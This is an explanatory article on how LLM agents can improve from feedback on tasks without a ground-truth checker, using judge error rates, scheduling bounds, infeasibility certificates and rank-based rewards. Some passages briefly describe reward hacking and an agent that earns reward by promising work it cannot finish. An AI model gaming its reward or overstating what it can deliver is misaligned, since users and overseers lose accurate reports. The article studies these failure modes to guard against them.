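# Improving LLM agents from feedback when no ground-truth checker exists

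## What is missing when there is no ground-truth checker?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. An agent can improve with practice. After it tries a task and receives feedback, the agent or its developers change whatever produced the attempt. The best-known successes of this approach come from mathematics and programming, where developers have a ground-truth checker, a procedure that reliably determines whether an output is correct or optimal. Examples are an answer key and a good suite of software tests. Much ordinary work, such as planning deliveries, scheduling staff or writing letters of legal advice, has no such checker, so an agent that does it has to improve using weaker signals.

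### The improvement loop

The loop has four steps: attempt, feedback, change, and a decision to accept or reject the change. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The feedback may be an error message, a number, a grade or a written comment.

*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) describes a compact improvement loop for agents that act in a physical or simulated space. The agent starts with an empty library of skills and memory notes and runs a batch of development tasks. An improver reads the records of those runs and edits the skills, the memory notes or both, and then the agent runs the tasks again. If the new batch is the best yet, the algorithm saves its library as the new best. If it has one fewer success than the best batch, the edited library stays in use, so one unlucky run does not undo an edit. If it has at least two fewer, the algorithm restores the best library.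 The algorithm also logs each change, its result and the hypothesis behind it.

Most of this could run on any task, except the line that counts successes. Without that count, the agent can still try, comment and edit, but it cannot tell whether an edit helped. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about self-improving systems generally. Each system selects its next version by a verdict on each attempt, and the program that gives the verdict existed before the loop began. Most tasks from real use come without such a program and have to wait until someone writes one. If the agent writes its own tests, it also controls what counts as an improvement. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this as a source of failure in itself, and cites earlier findings that models correct themselves unreliably without informative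 outside feedback.

Feedback can be used to change the current answer, the harness or the model's weights. Revising the answer takes the least work but does not affect later tasks. The harness is everything around a fixed model that shapes its behaviour. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as instructions, plans, tools, skills and memory. A person can read a change to the harness and reverse it. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Changing them takes many rollouts, and a person cannot understand the result by reading them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed cycle of four processes, which are acquiring training data, selecting from it, changing the weights and revising the answer. An automated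 evaluation layer accompanies all four.

How long an error lasts also depends on what the change affects. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the model writes a draft, receives one criticism and makes one revision. A model-based verifier then chooses which of the two versions the user gets, and only an accepted revision can add a lesson to the harness. A wrong judgement by the verifier therefore harms both the current answer and later tasks.

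Having a model repeatedly revise its output using its own feedback goes back to *Self-Refine* (2023), in which one model drafts an output, comments on it and rewrites it, using three prompts and no training. *Reflexion* (2023) carried experience over from one trial to the next.

### Three situations that look alike

Tasks "without ground truth" differ in how much a computer can still work out.

In some planning problems, the optimum is unknown, but any two feasible plans can still be ranked exactly. Suppose a courier firm is planning the day's rounds for its vans. A short program can run a feasibility check, which tests whether a plan breaks any hard constraint (every parcel must be on exactly one van, and no van may be over its load). It can also compute an objective score, here the total distance. With five stops, a computer can try every order and find the best one. With a large fleet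 and delivery windows it often cannot, so the firm knows that a plan of 2,100 kilometres beats one of 2,300 but not whether 1,900 was possible. A scheduler with more requests than it can serve has the same problem. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) train models on problems of this type in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*. In their routing example, the evaluator checks that a tour visits every city exactly once and that the program finished in time, then computes the tour's cost without using a reference solution.

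A café rota looks like the same sort of problem, but it is harder. The hard rules (every shift covered, nobody in two places at once) and the wage bill are easy to state. But the manager also wants a rota that the staff will like, and only some of what that requires is written down. It may depend on who had the last three Sundays off, or who should not open on the morning after closing late. The manager often discovers such a requirement when somebody complains. A score computed from the hard rules and the wage bill measures those correctly, but an agent can raise it while making the rota worse. Zhang and colleagues give an example from customer service, where an agent that issues a refund must also obtain confirmation beforehand and report afterwards. These duties are in company policy but not in the task, so a checker written from the task text alone would pass an agent that skipped both.

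Suppose a tenant asks for advice on whether the landlord may keep the deposit. A program can confirm that a cited statute exists, but no formula can score the advice. Someone has to read it and judge whether it is right, complete and clear. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes open-ended tasks, such as creative writing and summarisation, as ones where an output y for an input x has a hidden quality Q(x, y) for which no verifier exists. Feedback on these tasks can therefore come only from the judgements of people or models.

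A developer who treats the café rota like the delivery plan will get an agent that does very well on only the part of the objective that was written down. A developer who asks a language model which of two delivery plans is shorter is relying on an opinion when arithmetic would give an exact answer. Many real jobs mix all three situations, so it seems sensible to compute whatever can be computed and use judgement for the rest.

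### Judges and their errors

For that remainder, developers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that grades one output or compares two. They often give it a rubric, a list of explicit criteria to score separately. The judge's grade is a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the quality people care about.

A judge that answers only "pass" or "fail" can fail good outputs or pass bad ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of good outputs it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs it passes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%. The judge alone rejected 10.8% and alone accepted 0.9%. The agreement figure does not separate the two kinds of error, but the two rates do. The judge passed about 85% of the answers the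 humans accepted (61.2 out of 72.0) and about 3% of those they rejected (0.9 out of 28.0). It was strict, often failing answers that were accurate but underspecified. The human raters had an official answer to each question, which a tenant's adviser would not have.

These rates distort any score that the judge produces. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the share that the judge passes is, on average,

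pass rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the legal example humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a laxer judge, which passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. It overstates quality whenever the true share is below 75% and understates it above. It also shrinks progress: a real rise from 50% to 60% would show up as a rise from 60% to 66%.

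An improvement loop can still work when a judge's scores understate the difference between two versions, because the better version still scores higher on average. Errors that favour one version over another are more serious, which is why it matters to separate noise from bias. Noise is judge error that averages out over many cases, as when the same judge grades the same letter differently on two runs. Bias doesn't average out because it favours one kind of output. Reliability studies cited in *Judging the Judges* (2026) found both in single LLM judges. Grades varied between random seeds (noise), and judges responded to the order and length of the candidates (bias).

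A made-up example shows the difference. Version A of an agent gives good advice 60% of the time and version B 50%, and the judge passes 90% of good letters from either. If it also passes 10% of the bad letters from either, A scores 58% and B 50%, and the loop keeps the right one. But suppose that B writes longer letters, and that the judge therefore passes 40% of B's bad ones. B now scores 65%. More test cases will not help; they only make the wrong ranking look more certain. (How much error of each sort a loop can absorb is a question with its own literature.)

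Developers can measure the two rates by running the judge over a small set of outputs that already have trusted labels, here called an anchor set, and counting how many of the good outputs and how many of the bad ones it passes, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. The estimates are rough when the set is small. In one setting, Lee and colleagues computed that it took about 200 labelled examples to narrow the corrected accuracy to a range of ten percentage points. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines instead treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

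Even with a perfect judge, a developer who tries many versions on the same tasks and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. The remedy is a held-out set of tasks used only to measure the results. *Autorubric* (2026) has this problem and is open about it. After training a small model on rubric grades, the researchers scored ten checkpoints on 81 prompts, picked the best one, and reported a rise from 0.756 to 0.795 on those same 81 prompts. Some of that gain is probably real, but the best of ten noisy scores tends to overstate the checkpoint's true performance. Zhang and colleagues split their tasks into three sets before starting. They worked on one, used another to decide whether to keep an edit, and held back the third. They kept the edits from four of 32 rounds.

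### Why the answer-key recipe does not carry over

When a task has a checker, the standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, as computed by a fixed rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the clearest public account. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code for programming contests against test cases. A second reward covered only the format of the output. The model had no human-written reasoning to imitate, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

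The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task; DeepSeek-R1's training used 16. Each attempt i receives a reward r_i, and the method turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero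 and the model learns nothing from the group. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, trained a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

GRPO's formula needs only the differences in reward between attempts, not a best possible reward, so much of the work on tasks without a checker uses it. But the formula accepts any number as a reward, so it works the same way with a biased judge's grades as with results from an answer key.

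A yes-or-no reward fails for the courier firm because there is no reference plan to match, and rewarding feasibility alone gives every legal plan the same score. Once the model reliably produces legal plans, all the advantages are zero and it stops learning, however long its routes are. The distances themselves can serve as rewards, but raw scores cause other problems.

For the rota and the tenant's letter, the reward itself is doubtful. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models (networks trained to predict a preference score) for reasoning tasks, because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which training finds ways to raise the reward without doing the task better. They had no alternative for general helpfulness, but they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because they had found that more steps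 could lead to hacking. They name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. *From RLVR to RLSVR* adds that a substitute evaluator introduces its own bias, uses computation on every rollout and limits the learner to the evaluator's level of competence. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mainly claims that training withstands erroneous rewards, but it acknowledges that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

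Answer keys have errors too, so the contrast with them should not be overstated. Strictly ground-truth checkers are rarer than benchmarks suggest. SWE-bench, for example, is a widely used collection of real software bugs for agents to fix, with tests to check the repairs. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks in a cleaned-up version, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

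A model can still improve for a while from its own judgements, because judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. For example, a model may recognise a better letter than it can yet write. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, built a training method on this gap, with no human annotation and no stronger model as teacher. On creative writing, human readers preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* also warns that rubric-based judges are often imprecise and do not change during training, which gives the model being trained time to find their weak points.

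## How can a schedule be scored when nobody knows the best one?

An objective score ranks feasible schedules, but a developer who doesn't know the best attainable score can't tell whether 65 is nearly perfect or mediocre. An upper bound, a number that no feasible schedule's score can exceed, partly answers this question and often takes little computation.

### Four requests and eight hours

A consultant has eight hours and four requests. Request A takes 4 hours and is worth 40, B takes 3 hours and is worth 27, C takes 3 hours and is worth 24, and D takes 2 hours and is worth 14. An unfinished request earns nothing. Together the requests need 12 hours, so the consultant cannot finish them all. An agent picks B, C and D, which fill the day exactly and are worth 65 in total.

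The agent has earned 65 of the 105 that the four requests are worth, or 62%, but no schedule could have earned all 105. A fairer comparison is with the most the consultant could earn if doing part of a job earned the same part of its value. The best plan would then take the jobs in order of value per hour: all of A (10 an hour), all of B (9 an hour) and, in the remaining hour, a third of C (8 an hour). This plan is worth 40 + 27 + 8 = 75. Every schedule of whole jobs is still allowed when part-jobs are, so none can be worth more than 75. The agent has therefore earned at least 65/75, or about 87%, of the best possible value.

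This example has only four requests, so a computer can try all 16 combinations. Twelve fit into the day, and the best is A and B, worth 67. The agent's schedule is actually worth 97% of the optimum.

| Schedule | Requests served | Hours used | Value | Share of the 105 requested | Share of the upper bound (75) | Share of the optimum (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 3 | 8 | 65 | 62% | 87% | 97% |
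| A, B | 2 | 7 | 67 | 64% | 89% | 100% |

A perfect agent scores only 64% of the requested value, so a developer who reads that figure as a mark out of 100 will keep trying to fix an agent that cannot improve. Counting the hours worked ranks the worse schedule first, and so does counting the requests served, by three to two.

The upper bound places the unknown optimum between 65 and 75. Further improvement can therefore add at most 10, the optimality gap, though the achievable gain may be smaller. If the agent switches to A and B, the gap falls to 8 and stays there however long the agent trains, because the bound is higher than any schedule can score.

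We can get a better bound by considering schedules with and without A separately. Any two of B, C and D take at least 5 hours, so a schedule that includes A has room for only one of them and is worth at most 40 + 27 = 67. A schedule without A is worth at most 27 + 24 + 14 = 65. No schedule can therefore be worth more than 67, and A and B together are worth exactly that. Many exact solvers treat larger problems similarly, splitting the possibilities into cases and discarding any case whose bound is no better than a schedule they have already found.

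### Where bounds come from

The bound of 75 came from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem in which one rule is looser or missing. Every schedule that obeys the original rules also obeys the looser ones, so the best relaxed score is at least as good as the best real score. Dropping the eight-hour limit is also a relaxation, and it gives a bound of 105. The share of requested value therefore compares a schedule with an upper bound too, though a very loose one. A useful relaxation makes the problem easy to solve but keeps the rules that really limit the score.

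When the aim is to minimize something, such as the finishing time, the same reasoning gives a lower bound. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026) studies the job shop problem, in which each job must visit a series of machines in a fixed order and the last job should finish as early as possible. Its main instance has 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. If jobs could share machines without waiting, they would all be done after 522,298 time units, the length of the longest job. No real schedule can finish sooner. Finding this bound only requires adding up the processing times in each job, although a schedule must place 100,000 operations.

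In a second family of problems, two vehicles carry the jobs between machines. The best published bounds ignored the vehicles' empty trips. Every job starts at a loading station and never returns there, so a vehicle that has delivered one job must travel back empty to fetch the next. With 20 jobs and two vehicles, that makes at least 18 empty trips. When Albrecht and colleagues included these trips, the new bounds were higher than eleven published results, so those results are impossible on the problem files as distributed. They also proved eight published schedules optimal. Researchers can therefore use a bound to find faulty reference values as well as to grade an agent.

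Some relaxations assume the future is known. Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, built a scheduler for computing tasks that autonomous vehicles send to nearby servers. The scheduler has to work with only the tasks that have arrived so far. Zakerian gave the whole task list in advance to CP-SAT, an open-source solver, to get an upper bound on the score of any schedule. The scheduler reached 87% of that bound, so it scored at most 13% below the best possible schedule.

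The bound can't establish Zakerian's claim that the scheduler is near-optimal under steady load. Some of the 13% gap may be a real shortfall, and some may be achievable only by a scheduler that knows future tasks in advance. Zakerian also added LLM agents that adjusted the scheduler's settings, and they gained nothing under steady load. That result is consistent with the claim, but it shows only that those agents found no improvement. When a surge of urgent tasks arrived midway, the agents beat the fixed scheduler by 0.005, a small but statistically significant amount.

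### Best-known solutions as a moving reference

On public benchmarks, researchers often compare a schedule with the best published one. That published schedule may not be optimal, since it proves only that the optimum is at least as good. A bound, by contrast, limits how good the optimum can be.

The record for the 100-job problem was 533,080, set with a commercial solver. Albrecht and colleagues gave the problem to a coding agent that had only open-source tools, and checked every schedule with an independent program. A solver that the agent wrote eventually reached 525,515. A later session in the study lowered that by at least another 126 units.

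When the study began, a schedule of 533,080 matched the record, so it scored as perfect. Once the solver had reached 525,515, the same schedule was 1.4% too long compared with the new record. It was 2.1% too long compared with the lower bound at both times. A developer who tracks an agent over months should therefore keep the bound fixed, or recompute the old scores whenever a reference changes, so that a new record doesn't look like a decline in the agent.

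Together, the two numbers give a range that must contain the optimum. Before the study, that range was 522,298 to 533,080. The solver's schedule of 525,515 narrowed it by 70%. On two related problems of the same size, the same solver found schedules as long as the lower bound, so their optima are now known.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) collects 1,132 scheduling problems and puts them into plain English. Its reference values are proven optima for some problems and best-known values for others. A model that matches a best-known value may still have missed the best schedule.

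### Impossible, or only not found?

Sometimes the question is whether any schedule of a certain kind exists. One example proves that it does, but a failed search does not prove that none exists. Albrecht and colleagues had an agent search for schedules exactly as long as the lower bound. On one problem only one of 34 runs succeeded, and the same happened on another. On a third problem all 58 runs failed, and nobody yet knows whether such a schedule exists.

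Language models that write out a schedule directly often fail to find even a feasible one. Sharma and Sharma tested 13 models without solvers or other tools. On project scheduling, where activities of fixed length share limited resources, GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 57% of the easy problems, 23% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Every problem had a reference solution, so a feasible schedule existed even when the model didn't find one. An agent's statement that no schedule fits is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

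A certificate of infeasibility is much stronger. It is a set of constraints, preferably small, that provably cannot all hold. The usual form is an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines as a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, although every smaller subset can. One way to find such a set is the deletion filter, which removes constraints one at a time and tests whether the rest can be satisfied.

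The consultant's day shows the procedure. Start by demanding all four requests.

1. Drop A. The others fit into 8 hours, so A is part of the conflict and goes back in.
2. Drop B. A, C and D still need 9 hours, so B can stay out.
3. Drop C. A and D fit, so C goes back in.
4. Drop D. A and C fit, so D goes back in.

This leaves A, C and D, which need 9 hours although any two of them fit. Anyone can check the certificate by adding three numbers. Trying D first would have led to A, B and C instead. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) warns that one problem may contain many such sets and that its own tool for finding them may not return the smallest. The consultant's day has three such sets, the third being A, B and D. A is in all of them, so serving three clients means turning A away.

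A certificate shows that the requirements can't all be met, but what to give up depends on the values. Solvers can help with that choice. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how commercial solvers repair an impossible problem by allowing constraints to be violated for a penalty. If the consultant's day could run one hour longer, A, B and D would fit and earn 81 instead of 67. An agent can report this so that the consultant can decide whether to extend the day.

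A reward for every item served works against such an agent. If it takes A and B and correctly declines the rest, it earns two points, while an agent that takes B, C and D earns three. If nothing checks the hours, an agent that promises to serve all four clients earns four. Some requests are impossible to fulfill, such as the roughly 1.5% of time-critical tasks in Zakerian's tests that could not meet their deadlines even on an empty system. The lost points do no harm by themselves when training compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, because every honest attempt loses the same number, but they do harm if an attempt can earn them by accepting work it cannot finish.

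It seems better to score the feasible schedule's value against the bound and treat refusals separately. When an agent claims that a group of requests is impossible, a program can check the certificate. Without a valid certificate, the claim counts only as "not found".

Many systems blur this distinction in their records. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes an evaluation that counts infeasibility findings, time-outs and unreadable output all as failures to produce a schedule. This is reasonable on a benchmark where every problem has a solution, because "infeasible" then means that the model stated the problem wrongly. Real requests can be impossible to satisfy, and this grouping would then hide that finding, which is the most useful part of the answer.

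*ORPilot* (2026) presents a tool that turns business descriptions into optimisation models. When the solver reports that no solution exists, the tool asks the language model to revise its formulation. This helps if the formulation was wrong, but if the user's own requirements conflict, a revision can produce a schedule only by dropping something the user needs. *ORPilot* proposes first checking which of these is the cause and, if the requirements conflict, showing the user the conflict instead of retrying.

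### Handing the search to a solver

If a problem is small enough, an exact solver can find the best solution, and the agent's task is then to describe the problem correctly. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this.

Their method uses maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT problem has yes-or-no variables, hard clauses that a solution must satisfy, and weighted soft clauses that it should satisfy if possible. An exact solver finds the solution that satisfies every hard clause and leaves the least total weight of soft clauses unsatisfied. For the consultant, each of the three conflicts becomes a hard clause, such as "leave out at least one of A, B and C", and serving each client becomes a soft clause weighted by that client's value. The solver would choose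 A and B over B, C and D, because the first schedule leaves out clients worth 38 and the second leaves out clients worth 40.

In the pipeline, the model reads a description in ordinary language and may first write a plan that lists the variables, the hard rules and the preferences. It then writes a Python program that builds the clauses and calls the solver. If the program crashes or returns output in the wrong format, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times.

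The test set had 25 problems in each of three families, one of them scheduling, and each problem came with no preferences or with one of three sets of preferences (p1, p2 and p3). Orvalho and colleagues accepted an answer only if it was feasible and optimal according to their own reference encoding, which the models never saw. These are the acceptance rates on scheduling:

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-Coder |
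|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Program without a solver | 14% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| MaxSAT, no plan | 44% | 41% | 9% | 22% |
| MaxSAT with a plan | 59% | 56% | 8% | 4% |

The solver helped the two stronger models a lot, and planning helped them further. Planning made Qwen3-Coder much worse, perhaps because it could not turn its plans into working code. Preferences were harder to encode than rules. With a plan and no preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96% and GPT-5.5 reached 92%, but under p3 they fell to 36% and 20%. Each percentage is based on 25 problems, so one problem changes it by four points.

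The solver is exact, so the remaining failures come mostly from the model's encoding, with perhaps some from time-outs. Suppose a model encoding the consultant's day omitted the conflict between A, B and D. The solver would return exactly those three jobs, worth 81 and needing nine hours, and would correctly prove them optimal for the problem it was given. In the study, a reference encoding caught such answers, but someone using the method on real work has no reference encoding and so knows the optimum only for the problem as encoded.

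In one of the paper's examples, six jobs share one machine, with time slots numbered from 0. Job J1 has a deadline at time 0, but J2 and J3 must both run before it. Every valid schedule therefore misses that deadline, so the penalty for missing it is a lower bound on the total penalty. GPT-5.5's direct answer broke a hard rule by putting J1 before J2. With the solver, it produced a schedule that misses only J1's deadline and is therefore optimal.

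But the task also asked for the lexicographically earliest of equally good schedules. If that means comparing the start of J0 first, then J1 and so on, the printed answer is wrong. It starts J0 at time 4, whereas the order J5, J0, J3, J4, J2, J1 starts J0 at time 1 and misses the same single deadline. The acceptance test compares only feasibility and penalty, so it passes either schedule. (Whether an agent can write a check that catches such omissions is a separate problem.)

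### What happens as the search space grows

As problems grow, exact solving becomes slower and models that build a solution step by step do worse. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) studies this with a set of task families called OPT\*. Each family has a feasibility check for every step, an objective score for finished solutions, and a setting that makes the problems larger. One family is the knapsack problem, which has the same form as the consultant's day. In another, the model must find the best order of jobs on one machine, with late jobs penalized according to their weight.

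Five jobs can run in 120 orders, six in 720 and seven in 5,040. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no special training, gave a valid answer that matched the best value 57.7% of the time with five jobs, 44.3% with six and 36.3% with seven. In a fourth set, with seven jobs and a wider range of job lengths, it did so 37.3% of the time. The number of orders seems to matter more than the range of job lengths, although the sets also differed in other ways. These rates overstate how well the model can schedule on its own, because each test began from a partial schedule that a solver had chosen. When the same model made all four choices in a knapsack problem itself, only 12% of its solutions were feasible and 0.8% were optimal.

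Astorga and colleagues also derive a limit on success. If the optimum is equally likely to be any of N candidates, then

probability of finding it ≤ (I + ln 2) / ln N,

where I is the information about the optimum that the search has gathered. To allow a 50% chance with 5,040 candidates, I must be at least 3.6 (in natural-logarithm units). With 20 jobs and every order equally likely, it must be at least 20.5. A fixed amount of search that yields a fixed amount of information will therefore succeed less and less often. The formula does not predict the measured rates, since real problems offer clues (urgent, heavily weighted jobs usually go early) and the experiments did not measure I.

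Feasibility checks make the search more efficient, although they don't measure how good a solution is. In a tree search with Llama-3.2-3B on four of the families, 72.8% of the finished solutions were feasible and 10.9% were optimal when the search removed illegal steps and merged duplicates. When it didn't remove illegal steps, 16.4% were feasible and 3.7% were optimal. The model had no training on these tasks in either case.

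OPT\* has so far covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which chose each step in words. A strong agent that can code can instead write programs to search for a schedule. Albrecht and colleagues describe the best session on the 100-job problem, which began with four programs that tried to shorten a schedule of length 593,321 but only got it down to 592,865. The agent then set a target length, wrote a program to look for any schedule within it, and lowered the target after each success. About 35 minutes later it had a schedule of length 527,000, which the lower bound showed could be shortened by at most 0.9%.

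## How can an agent learn from scores without knowing the best score?

An upper bound on the score shows the most an agent could still gain, but not what to change. Comparing attempts can help show what to change, since a program can rank two feasible schedules without knowing the best one. These comparisons are hard to turn into a training signal because scores from different problems are on different scales, and a mediocre method that the model uses often can outweigh a better one that it uses rarely.

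Lin and colleagues designed a training method called RiVER (for "ranking-induced verifiable") to deal with both problems. Its tasks come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a series of programming contests on optimisation problems whose best possible score is often unknown. In one problem, 300 points drift across a plane for 1,000 time steps, and a program must bond them into ten groups of 30. The contest's evaluator checks that the bonds are legal and computes a score from the sum of the distances between bonded points, each measured when the bond is made. Each problem has many instances, or specific cases, such as one set of starting positions and velocities.

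### From scores to rewards

One training step of RiVER goes as follows.

1. The model reads a problem and writes 16 programs.
2. The evaluator runs all 16 on the same ten hidden instances.
3. A program that crashes, runs out of time or breaks a constraint fails that instance. The others each get an objective score.
4. The method ranks the programs on each instance separately. Programs that tie share the average of the places they occupy.
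5. It converts each rank into a reward, with a large bonus for the winner.
6. It averages each program's ten rewards and passes the average to GRPO as that program's advantage.

In a group of G programs, a program that fails an instance earns −1 there and a program that comes first on its own earns +1. Any other program, with rank r, earns

reward = (G − 1 − r) / (G − 3), limited to between 0 and 1, minus 0.5.

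With 16 programs, second place gets 0.5, eighth place gets 0.04 and the last two places get −0.5. Two programs tied for first each have rank 1.5 and get 0.5, so duplicates of the best program do not all get the bonus for first place.

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing when all 16 programs fail, because their rewards are equal. RiVER does not adjust the rewards for the group's average or spread, so each program keeps its reward of −1 and training makes it less likely.

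Lin and colleagues also work out why a model can learn more from scores than from a pass-or-fail check. If a share p_z of the model's attempts receives feedback z, the chance that a whole group of G attempts receives the same feedback is the sum of p_z^G over all values of z. If a model writes legal programs 95% of the time, checking only legality gives the same result for all 16 programs in 44% of groups. With a score that has ten equally common values, this almost never happens.

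### Why raw scores mislead

The simplest alternative is to average each program's raw scores over the instances. Three invented programs show how this goes wrong.

| Program | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9,000 | 10 | 12 | 3,007 | 2.33 |
| P2 | 8,800 | 40 | 45 | 2,962 | 1.33 |
| P3 | 8,500 | 30 | 30 | 2,853 | 2.33 |

P1 has the highest average score, although it comes last on two of the three instances, with about a quarter of P2's score. Its 200-point lead on instance 1 outweighs the 63 points it loses to P2 on the other two. Ordinary GRPO would give P1 an advantage of +1.03 and P2 only +0.32, so training would push hardest towards P1. Lin and colleagues call this scale dominance. Ranking within each instance removes this effect and puts P2 first.

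Ranking also discards the margins between scores, which sometimes matter. If the three instances were three days' earnings, P1 would have earned 137 euros more than P2, and the business should prefer P1. Ranks make more sense when some scores are larger only because their instances are larger. If every instance has a good upper bound, a developer could instead divide each score by its bound, which removes most of the difference in scale and keeps the relative margins.

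The other problem, frequency dominance, arises because GRPO assigns an advantage to each attempt rather than to each method. Suppose that one program in a group uses an excellent method, nine are minor variants of a mediocre one and six are poor. On a single instance, the numbers could look like this:

| Method | Programs | Score | GRPO advantage, each | GRPO advantage, total | RiVER reward, each | RiVER reward, total |
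|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 100 | +1.76 | +1.76 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Mediocre | 9 | 70 | +0.63 | +5.70 | +0.19 | +1.73 |
| Poor | 6 | 20 | −1.24 | −7.46 | −0.38 | −2.31 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces the nine mediocre programs, taken together, 3.2 times as strongly as the excellent one. Ignoring GRPO's limits on the size of an update, mediocre programs outweigh the best one whenever their number times their average advantage exceeds the best program's advantage. The excellent method could still win in the long run, since each example of it is reinforced more strongly, but only if the model keeps producing it. RiVER's bonus for the winner cuts the ratio to 1.7 in this example, which reduces frequency dominance but doesn't remove it.

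### What RiVER's training achieved

Lin and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, on 12 contest problems. They tested the models on ALE-Bench, a benchmark built from earlier AtCoder heuristic contests, which converts a model's scores into a contest rating that can be compared with those of human entrants. Qwen3-8B's rating rose from 845 to 987 and GLM-Z1-9B's from 805 to 962. Both models started low, and their new ratings still place them only in the top 77.5% and 78.8% of human entrants.

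The gains on ordinary programming problems, where a solution either passes every test or fails, were more surprising because the training had included no such problems. Average accuracy across two versions of LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming problems) and a set from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) rose by 2.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 for GLM-Z1-9B.

The researchers also trained both models with simpler rewards to find out which parts of the reward mattered. The table shows the ALE-Bench rating and the average change, in percentage points, across the three pass-or-fail tests.

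| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B rating | Qwen3-8B pass-or-fail | GLM-Z1-9B rating | GLM-Z1-9B pass-or-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 845 | – | 805 | – |
| Raw average score | 903 | +0.2 | 886 | +1.9 |
| 1 for the highest raw average, 0 for the rest | 926 | −0.1 | 915 | +2.2 |
| Scores normalised within each instance | 935 | −0.4 | 929 | +1.9 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | −0.1 | 931 | +1.1 |
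| RiVER | 987 | +2.4 | 962 | +3.5 |

Every reward improved the ALE-Bench rating, and removing differences in scale helped both models. On pass-or-fail tasks, training on raw scores alone barely changed Qwen3-8B but gave GLM-Z1-9B more than half of RiVER's gain. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on raw scores improves contest ratings but doesn't carry over to ordinary programming, which fits the Qwen3-8B result better than the GLM-Z1-9B result.

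They suggest that raw-score training teaches a model to exploit the size of the scores on particular instances. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalised scores and evenly spaced ranks both remove the scale problem, yet did no better on Qwen3-8B's pass-or-fail tests. Rewarding only the winner on raw scores didn't help there either. The gain seems to need both ranking within instances and extra weight on the winner. But the differences are small and reported without error ranges, so methods with similar results could easily change order in another training run.

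The programs also improved. On the drifting-points problem, the untrained Qwen3-8B grouped points by their position in the input list, which is unrelated to their location. After training on raw scores, the best program started each group with one point and added the points closest to it. After training with RiVER, the best program added whichever point was closest to any member of the group so far, which gave more compact groups and lower bond costs.

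### When feasible answers are rare

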